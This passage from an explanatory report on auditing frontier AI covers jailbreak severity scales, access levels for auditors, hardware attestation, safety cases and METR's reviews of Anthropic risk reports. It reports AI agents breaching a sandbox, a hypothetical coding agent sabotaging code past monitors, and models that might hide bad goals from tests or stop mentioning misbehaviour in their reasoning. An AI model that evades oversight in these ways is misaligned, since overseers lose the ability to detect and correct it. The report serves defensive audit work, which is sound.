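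Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic argued that all safeguards in the industry have such weaknesses and that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

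After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily attackers can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. Anthropic's scale covers what an attacker gains as well as what the attacker needs, whereas Common Criteria's attack potential covers only the latter.

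With such a scale, an auditor could report that testers found no jailbreak of level 2 or above. But the score falls if other tools can already do the same thing, so a jailbreak's score may drop merely because other dangerous tools have become available. The developer that wrote this scale also benefits from low scores, so an auditor would want an outside body to adopt or revise it first.

### Formal proof of wider safety properties

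Red-teaming cannot rule out attacks that nobody has tried, so formal proof is attractive for more than showing robustness to small changes in images. In formal verification, engineers specify exactly what a system must never do, describe the system mathematically, and prove that the description satisfies the rule. A program can check each step of the proof. An auditor then does not need to test a sample of attacks, because the proof covers every input that the description allows.

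Proof is most practical for the ordinary software around a model. Engineers might prove that the hospital's software lets the chatbot access only the logged-in patient's records. The proof would hold whatever an attacker persuaded the chatbot to attempt, and it wouldn't require anyone to understand how the model works. Dziemian and colleagues similarly recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

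The main objection is that a proof shows only that the description satisfies the rule, and the rule may leave out something important. For example, the hospital's rule about records would not stop the chatbot from giving a patient dangerous advice. Engineers could add a rule such as "never give advice that harms a patient", but they would need a mathematical description of illness and of how patients react to advice. They could test that description against medical evidence, but they couldn't prove it correct.

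The description can also differ from the real system. In AISI's simulated network, a misconfigured router gave the attacking models a better starting position than the designers had intended. Even a flawless proof based on the intended design could have failed to apply to the network the models attacked.

An auditor could therefore give an opinion that a proof is valid for a stated rule and list of assumptions. To say anything about the hospital's actual system, the auditor would also have to check those assumptions, for example by inspecting how staff configured the software and who can change it. For narrow rules about access to records, checking them may be little more than a conventional security audit, but for a rule about harm to patients, most of the uncertainty would remain in the assumptions.

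## The access and records an auditor needs

To find out how staff configured a hospital's chatbot, or whether its developer ran the tests it describes, an auditor has to see things that the public can't. Financial auditors gather evidence in five standard ways, which Solarova and colleagues list in their study of the European platform audits. Each has a counterpart for AI:

| Procedure | In a financial audit | In an audit of an AI developer | Main weakness for AI |
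|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read invoices and contracts | Read test logs, code, filter settings and release approvals | Documents may describe the intended design instead of what is running |
| Observation | Watch staff count the stock | Watch staff run a safety test or respond to an alert | Staff may be more careful when someone is watching |
| Inquiry | Ask managers about an unusual payment | Interview the engineers, the testers and the people who approved the release | People may forget, guess or protect their employer |
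| Confirmation | Ask the bank for the account balance | Ask a cloud company how much computing power the developer rented, or a hospital which incidents it reported | For many claims, no outsider has the information |
| Re-performance | Recalculate the interest on a loan | Rerun a test on the same version with the same instructions and scoring | Answers vary from run to run |

These procedures work best on systems that change slowly, such as payroll software, whereas a developer may change a chatbot's filters overnight.

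Inquiry is the weakest procedure unless other evidence supports the answers. In one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had only the company's word for it. Kim and colleagues use interviews more systematically, with separate questions for each group involved with an AI system, from managers to the people it affects. They also examine data, models and test results. A nurse who deals with the hospital chatbot's mistakes, for example, might contradict what the developer's managers believe.

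### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Re-performance and new tests both depend on how much of the system the auditor can reach. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
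- White-box access opens up the whole model. The auditor can read its weights and activations, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as its code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A chatbot accepts too many possible messages to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If an attempt to extract a patient's record fails, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because the developer may use the same model elsewhere without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

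White-box access helps an auditor search for failures. With an image classifier, for example, the auditor can calculate which small change to each pixel would push it furthest towards a mistake, instead of trying changes at random. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples, so an auditor who can't fine-tune a model may underestimate what someone who stole it could do with it.

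White-box access could also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. Black-box access only lets the auditor collect examples of the model's answers, while white-box access also lets them train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a user said they were conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But a better classifier might succeed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

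Their case for white-box access, which rests on a review of other people's experiments, is stronger for images than for text. They note that gradient methods, which direct the search for attacks on images, are harder to use on words. Some black-box attacks on language models, including handwritten ones, are competitive with white-box ones. However, researchers found several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on openly available models and then trying the results on the closed ones. Keeping a model's internals secret therefore doesn't fully protect it from attacks developed with white-box methods.

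*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. Black-box access is also less risky for the developer than deeper access, and it works whatever the model's design. This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is insufficient, since an audit may need more than the minimum. But the paper goes too far in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. They may not match if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, or if the developer gave the auditor a different version.

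Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) later made the categories more precise in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by separating access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. They also point out that deeper access can correct overestimates of danger as well as underestimates, because an auditor with more context and more runs is less likely to exaggerate.

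Even black-box access can vary. An auditor may get only the public product, or may also get the model's written reasoning, a version without refusal training, and permission to switch off the filters. These extras help the auditor tell a model that can't do something from one that merely refuses. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "grey-box access" unless it lists what the developer allowed.

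### What different claims require

White-box access would be of little use for checking whether managers followed a release policy, and a complete set of meeting minutes wouldn't show whether a filter works. The table gives plausible evidence for five common kinds of claim:

| Claim | Records to obtain | Independent check | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't give serious help with biological weapons | Internal test results, and a version without refusal training | Specialists try to draw out the ability, including by fine-tuning | They may lack the time or skill, or the model may hold back |
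| The chatbot's filter protects patients' records in the live service | Filter settings and logs from the live service | Attack the live service, then test the filter separately | The logs may record only the attacks that the filter caught |
| Version 3.2 missed nine of 1,000 simulated emergencies | Every transcript, the scoring rules and a list of all test runs | Rerun part of the test, and have other doctors grade the replies | The developer may have repeated the test and reported the best result |
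| Staff followed the safety policy before release | The policy in force at the time, dated approvals and any exceptions | Compare the dates with the release log, and interview those who approved it | Staff may have written the approval afterwards, or signed without reading |
| The developer reported every serious incident | The incident register, complaints and monitoring alerts | Choose complaints and hospital records, and look for each one in the register | Harm that nobody noticed won't be in any record |

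An auditor needs the list of all test runs because a developer could repeat a test and report only the best result. For example, a chatbot that misses 1.5% of emergencies on average has about a 12% chance of meeting a limit of 10 misses in a test of 1,000 emergencies. If the developer runs the test five times with new simulated patients, the chance that at least one run meets the limit is nearly half. The transcripts of that run would be genuine, so an auditor who saw only those would find nothing wrong. The auditor could check for the other four runs by comparing the developer's list with records of the computing power used.

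It matters where an audit of incidents starts. An auditor who investigates entries from the incident register can find out whether they are accurate, but can't find incidents that were never recorded. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts, so they start from suppliers' bills and look for each one in the accounts.

### Whether the tested system is the deployed one

An auditor who has tested version 3.2 still needs to know that patients are using that version. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists many changes that can occur under the same product name. A developer may fine-tune the model, alter its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save memory). A routing error can also send some requests to a badly configured server, so even an honest developer may not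 know that patients are getting a different system.

Version records are the simplest evidence. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. On the day of the test, the auditor can record hashes of the model's weights, the system prompt, the filters and the routing rules. The auditor can then compare them with the developer's release log and with hashes of the files on randomly chosen live servers. This takes little effort, but the auditor has to trust that each server is using the files it stores.

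**Statistical tests** look for differences in the text itself. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses companies that sell access to a named model but secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. The auditor sends about 200 requests and runs a genuine copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

> score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

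Honest companies use different settings, which can make all the answers slightly more or less surprising. The method first adjusts for one of these settings, temperature, so that the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more of these than an honest company's settings would normally produce, the auditor has grounds to suspect a substitution.

On 26 services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a tenth of requests went to another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing.

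This method is only partly useful to a safety auditor. It requires the weights of the genuine model, which outsiders don't have for most frontier systems. It is also designed not to flag changes to system prompts and sampling settings, which can affect safety. In one test, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The hospital is worried about a similar case, since versions 3.2 and 3.3 of its chatbot probably write very similar answers.

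**Hardware attestation** aims to replace trust in the developer with trust in a chip. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. An attested test works roughly like this:

1. The developer loads the model into the protected area, and the auditor loads the test.
2. The chip calculates hashes of the model, the test and the software that runs them.
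3. The test runs, and the chip signs the hashes together with the result, using a secret key.
4. The auditor checks the signature with the chip's manufacturer.
5. When the live service starts, its chip signs the hash of the model it has loaded, and anyone can compare this with the hash from the test.

An auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that allows this. It ran a small language model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 for the same model on a graphics processor without protection.

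Newer chips extend the protection to graphics processors, which has removed most of that cost. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, measured how much time attestation added to work that was already running in a protected environment:

| Task | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Running MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam | 1% to 13% |
| A session of 50 questions | 4% to 13% |
| Answering a single question | 84% to 198% |

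The models in these tests had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. But Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the overhead of the protected environment itself with models of up to 397 billion parameters. It slowed answering by about 1% to 3% if engineers configured the software well, and by 30% to 40% if they didn't. For training, the overhead was 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai and may have an interest in low figures, though they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to check it. If their results hold more widely, overhead is no longer a good reason to refuse attestation.

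Someone also has to decide which hashes are correct. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency sign a list of approved hashes in advance, covering the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software, and store it in a public log so that the agency can't quietly change it later. A hospital's list would also need to cover the chatbot's filters, because the attested model's hash would still be correct if a filter were switched off.

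An auditor of an AI agent may need a record of its actions as well as its answers. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones, blocks those that don't match, and keeps a signed record for regulators. The attestation slowed the agents by less than 1%. The system uses another language model to judge whether actions comply with privacy law, so the record can prove what that model's judgment was but not that the judgment was correct.

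The most serious weakness of attestation is that someone with physical access to a server can forge it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the signals between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers used the device to extract a secret key from an Intel processor and forge attestations, including for work that ran without any protection. Intel told them that a software update can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors.

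Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, as do PAL*M and KNOX. This is reasonable for a hospital that rents machines from a cloud company it trusts, but much less so for an audit in which the developer owns the servers, because the developer being audited then has physical access to them. An auditor could insist that attested tests run in somebody else's data centre, or could accept attestations only from particular processors in places it has inspected.

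### Why developers limit access

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier AI companies, describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own work, testing safety with different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. To confirm a result, assessors can rerun a test, check whether its method is sound, or review the reasoning from evidence to conclusion.

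The Frontier Model Forum recognises that rerunning a test may require a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure. It says these are often hard to provide because the techniques may be commercially sensitive and the developer may be unable to share its infrastructure securely. It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary".

That principle is sensible if the auditor decides what is necessary, but a developer who makes that decision can withhold the record that would reveal a problem. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who can't get enough evidence has to say so in the conclusion, even if the developer had good reasons for refusing.

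Developers often have good reasons to limit an auditor's access. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words may be able to work out details of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another. A dishonest evaluator might use a version of the model without refusal training to plan a cyberattack, and leaked notes on how to get past a filter would be useful to criminals.

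Developers can reduce the risk of leaks in several ways. They can let auditors run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically, and record everything those accounts do. For the most sensitive material, auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. They also observe that developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets.

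Some checks are harder to reconcile with user privacy. The best evidence about the hospital's chatbot is in real conversations, which contain patients' medical details. In one approach that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor writes a test using an artificial copy of the model and data. The developer then runs the test on the real conversations and returns only the results. The auditor could then learn how many emergencies the chatbot missed without reading about any particular patient. But the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the test unaltered, unless the test ran under hardware attestation.

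Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some documents only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI could summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. A summary can omit important details, so an auditor should compare a random sample of the originals with their summaries in a secure room.

To provide access, the developer's staff also have to spend time preparing systems and answering questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

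### What recent evaluators received

Outside evaluators have often had little time to test models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually too short to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat those that went wrong.

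In its early 2026 pilot with four developers, METR tested their internal models, received information about the models' capabilities and the pace of progress, and wrote each company a private report. METR also used inquiry on a larger scale by surveying 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work. METR's later work inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research's four months inside OpenAI, should allow more observation and inspection than a short period of remote testing.

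It is hard to tell how typical these arrangements are. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and products, and that the contracts for deeper access are rarely public. Readers therefore often can't tell whether an evaluator checked the relevant records and found no problem, or never saw them.

More time isn't always better, because a developer may keep changing its model while the evaluators work. After 20 business days, the version they tested could be quite different from the one about to go on sale. An auditor can save a day or two at the end to repeat the most important tests on the final version and record its hashes.

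## The safety case as a way to argue from evidence to a conclusion

An auditor may finish an engagement with test results, red-teaming reports, release logs and interview notes, but none of these is a conclusion about safety. Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 tasks without causing harm. Red-teamers then find one way for it to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in, and engineers fix the weakness. One auditor might conclude that the agent is now safe because the only known weakness is gone. Another might think that a sandbox with one weakness probably has more. The auditors have the same evidence but draw different conclusions from it, and their disagreement is hard to settle if nobody has written the reasoning down.

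A safety case puts that reasoning in writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Its main parts are:

- The claim is what the developer wants others to accept.
- The context specifies the version, users and setting to which the claim applies.
- Sub-claims are smaller claims that together are enough to establish the main one.
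- Evidence supports the sub-claims.
- Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on but doesn't prove.
- Defeaters are possible reasons to doubt the argument. Some would make a claim false, while others would show only that the evidence doesn't support it.

The safety case comes largely from British regulation of nuclear power and other dangerous industries. It spread after 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators be required to show the regulator why each platform was safe enough, instead of only following detailed rules. In the 1990s, Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed a standard way to draw safety arguments as diagrams.

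### A small case for a coding agent

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot wants to use an AI agent to write some of the chatbot's code. It makes this claim:

> From January to March 2027, there is less than a 1% chance that version 5 of the coding agent will cause serious damage while it works on the chatbot.

Serious damage means leaked patient records, a day or more of lost service, or a fault in the released chatbot that could injure a patient. The agent works in a sandbox without internet access and cannot release code itself. An automated monitor checks the code it writes, and engineers then review that code before release.

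| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach patient records or the live service | Configuration records, and two weeks of failed attempts to break out | Nobody changes the sandbox's connections before April | An engineer adds a connection |
| At most one in 1,000 harmful changes gets past both the monitor and the engineers | In tests with planted faults, the monitor missed 5% and the engineers missed 2% | They don't tend to miss the same faults | The agent's sabotage may be subtler than the planted faults |
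| The agent attempts no more than five harmful changes | Logs show three attempts by version 4 in the previous three months | Version 5 behaves much like version 4 | Version 4 may have made attempts that nobody noticed |
| Serious damage can happen only through live systems or released code | Engineers and outside specialists listed possible accidents | They thought of every important route | The agent might persuade an employee to act for it |

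If the monitor misses 5% of harmful changes and the engineers miss 2% of those, one in 1,000 harmful changes gets through (0.05 × 0.02). With five attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 0.5%, which is below the 1% limit.

Suppose that in February an engineer connects the sandbox to the live database to investigate a bug and forgets to remove the connection. All the evidence in the table is still accurate. The configuration records were correct when the auditor inspected them, and the testers did fail to break out. But the agent can now alter the database without submitting code for the engineers to review. The monitor is the only safeguard left, and if it misses 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five gets through is about 23%. The true chance may be higher, because the developer tested the monitor on code and not on database commands.

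Because the developer wrote the assumption down, someone could have checked it automatically, for example by pausing the agent whenever the sandbox's connections changed. UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products, similarly requires developers to track indicators that reveal when part of the safety case no longer holds in real use.

A sandbox can also fail at a frontier developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

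### How reviewing a safety case differs from an audit opinion

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. The developer therefore has the burden of proof. An assessor can reject a safety claim if the argument doesn't support it, without showing that the system is dangerous.

In a safety case, the developer supplies both the evidence and the reasoning. A company undergoing a financial audit is also responsible for its own accounts, but it mostly gives the auditor figures and records, and the auditor decides what evidence would justify an opinion on them. Having the developer's reasoning saves the assessor time and exposes weak steps, but it may also lead the assessor to examine only the dangers the developer thought of.

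The assessor also has to judge separately whether the claim is true and whether the developer's argument shows that it is. A coding agent might be harmless even if its developer's safety case is poor. ISAE 3000 requires a developer making a claim to have a reasonable basis for it, so an auditor can't ignore a poor argument just because the conclusion is probably right.

A safety case is complete if every sub-claim rests on evidence or a stated assumption, and if the sub-claims together are enough to establish the main claim. For financial accounts, by contrast, accounting rules specify what a complete set contains. The last row of the coding agent's table is meant to satisfy the second condition for a safety case. It is the hardest row to support because there may be possible accidents that nobody has thought of.

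UL 4600 helps by giving developers long lists of hazards and common mistakes, many of which they must either cover in the safety case or justify leaving out. The standard, first published in 2020, also requires an independent assessment. But it doesn't prescribe particular tests or set an acceptable level of risk, so a safety case could still be easy to make if its limit on acceptable risk is weak.

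An accountant condenses all remaining doubts into one of a few standard opinions, whereas a safety case assessor can attach each doubt to the sub-claim it affects. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed this idea in *Assurance 2.0*, which they introduced in 2020. They want each step of the argument to be logically valid, so that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, and any doubt must be about a particular premise. The developer and the assessor search for specific reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and record how they resolved each one. They may leave some doubts unresolved, but they have to state them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

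Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest weighing evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the coding agent's monitor raises no alerts for a month. If the agent is harmless, the chance of this might be 95%. If it is sabotaging code in ways the monitor usually misses, the chance might be 80%. A month without alerts is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the agent is harmless, so it should barely increase anyone's confidence that it is. But the developer has to estimate the 80%, and may have no good basis for doing so when the kind of sabotage is new.

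### The Nimrod inquiry and confirmation bias

Critics object that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this argument and wants engineers to look instead for ways a system could be unsafe.

The Nimrod disaster is the best-known example. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, prepared mostly by the defence company BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems had left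 about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

Independent review did not prevent this. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that it had supported BAE Systems' work without reading the reports properly or checking them. Approval from an assessor who hasn't tested the argument adds no evidence that the system is safe.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. Searching for defeaters, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, serves the same purpose. But a developer that expects to succeed can choose defeaters that are easy to answer, so the search is much more convincing if outsiders take part and the developer has to respond to what they find.

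### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed public examples of such outside review are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The risk reports resemble safety cases, with a main conclusion, several supporting claims and evidence for each. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. It considered nine routes to this outcome, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

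For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may stop mentioning misbehaviour but continue to misbehave, so a monitor that reads its reasoning would miss more.

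Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This shows that questioning an assumption during a review can uncover a problem that testing the finished model might not have revealed.

METR agreed that the risk was low. However, it thought the model might be able to pursue bad goals "instinctively", without writing any reasoning about them. It considered this unlikely mainly because the model's abilities were limited and because of experience with earlier models. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power was used in training. It had planned to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but managed to interview only one.

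In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, which was that its newer model Claude Opus 4.6 also posed a very low risk of sabotage. But METR was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR argued that the model might recognise the artificial test scenarios, and that it had misbehaved in several ways that Anthropic's assessment had not caught.

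METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so any judgment of whether the release was justified at the time has to leave it out.

### When the conclusion is right but the argument is weak

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's ordinary tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none of them thought so.

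In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found several problems with the survey:

- Five employees had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five but not with the others, which could have biased the results.
- One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold, so it was inaccurate to say that none of the 16 thought it met the threshold.
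- The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". All 16 could have chosen it while believing that there was a 40% chance.
- Anthropic had described the survey to employees as a way of "ruling out or in" a dangerous level of ability, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish its conclusion, but still agreed with it because of METR's own evaluations and several months of public use. METR was unsure whether the model's inability to fully automate research implies that the risk is low, because a model that automated most of the work could still speed up AI progress dramatically. METR also didn't investigate in depth whether progress in automating AI research gives early warning of dangers in other fields, since it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

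An accountant would probably classify the miscounted answer differently. METR (2026) called it a "significant issue", which on METR's scale creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion. METR reserves "critical" for problems that would make it significantly disagree with that conclusion. The scale therefore measures how far a problem changes METR's own view, whereas an accountant judges materiality by a problem's effect on readers' decisions. A reader who had only Anthropic's report, and none of METR's own results, might reasonably have trusted the survey less after learning about the missing answer.

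Later reviews varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

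More access did not remove the disagreement about what the evidence meant. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't retrace all of the reasoning behind METR's published conclusions.

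### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines did not cover employees' or the public's use of models.

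In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It also described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During research, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain that the model will behave well. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. A safety case for one stage therefore can't simply be reused for the next. A model that was safe mainly because it had no internet access needs a new argument once employees use it for ordinary work.

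OpenAI names only its internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as reviewers of its decisions. It has not announced any outside review of its safety cases as a whole. The four outside assessors it appointed in November examine related evidence, and OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes their work as "complementing our safety cases". For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

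Apollo Research comes closest to reviewing a safety case. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it argued that developers can continue safely only if they can make the four claims about subversion that Apollo is now assessing at OpenAI. These claims cover training, testing, internal use and detection. But Apollo could find good support for all four without learning whether OpenAI's sandbox would contain a model that caused damage by mistake.

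## Who audits, who pays and who decides what is published

Outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research can examine a developer's evidence only if the developer lets them in, and they usually hope to come back. Anyone who relies on their conclusions needs to know how free they were to reach an unfavourable one. Independence has three parts:

- An auditor with independence of mind follows the evidence, whatever the developer hopes to hear.
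- An auditor with independence of money earns the same whatever the conclusion, and does not need the developer's next contract.
- An auditor with independence of publication decides which findings readers see. The developer may remove trade secrets or dangerous details, but not criticism.

An auditor's competence is separate from their independence. A retired professor who audits the hospital's chatbot without pay and publishes every finding could be completely independent and still miss a leak of patients' records because he knows little about security. An engineer who used to work for the developer might find the leak in an afternoon, but she may still own shares in the company.

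Nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, so rules on independence mostly concern money, jobs and contracts.

### How the client's money can bend a finding

Client payment can distort findings even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's evidence is borderline, and each of three auditors independently has a 30% chance of finding it good enough. A developer that can learn all three auditors' likely opinions before hiring the most lenient will get a favourable opinion 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% if the auditor is picked at random. Auditors who notice which firms win the contracts then have a reason to become more lenient.

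Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, faced this pressure before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate each one. Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant agency. A strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lenient ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. The government had certified the agencies, but that did not remove the incentive to be lenient.

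*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how such incentives affected credit ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged packages of debt more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team did. Both teams worked for the same agency, so differences between agencies can't explain the gap. The other study compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

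### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measure each factory's emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report.

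Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
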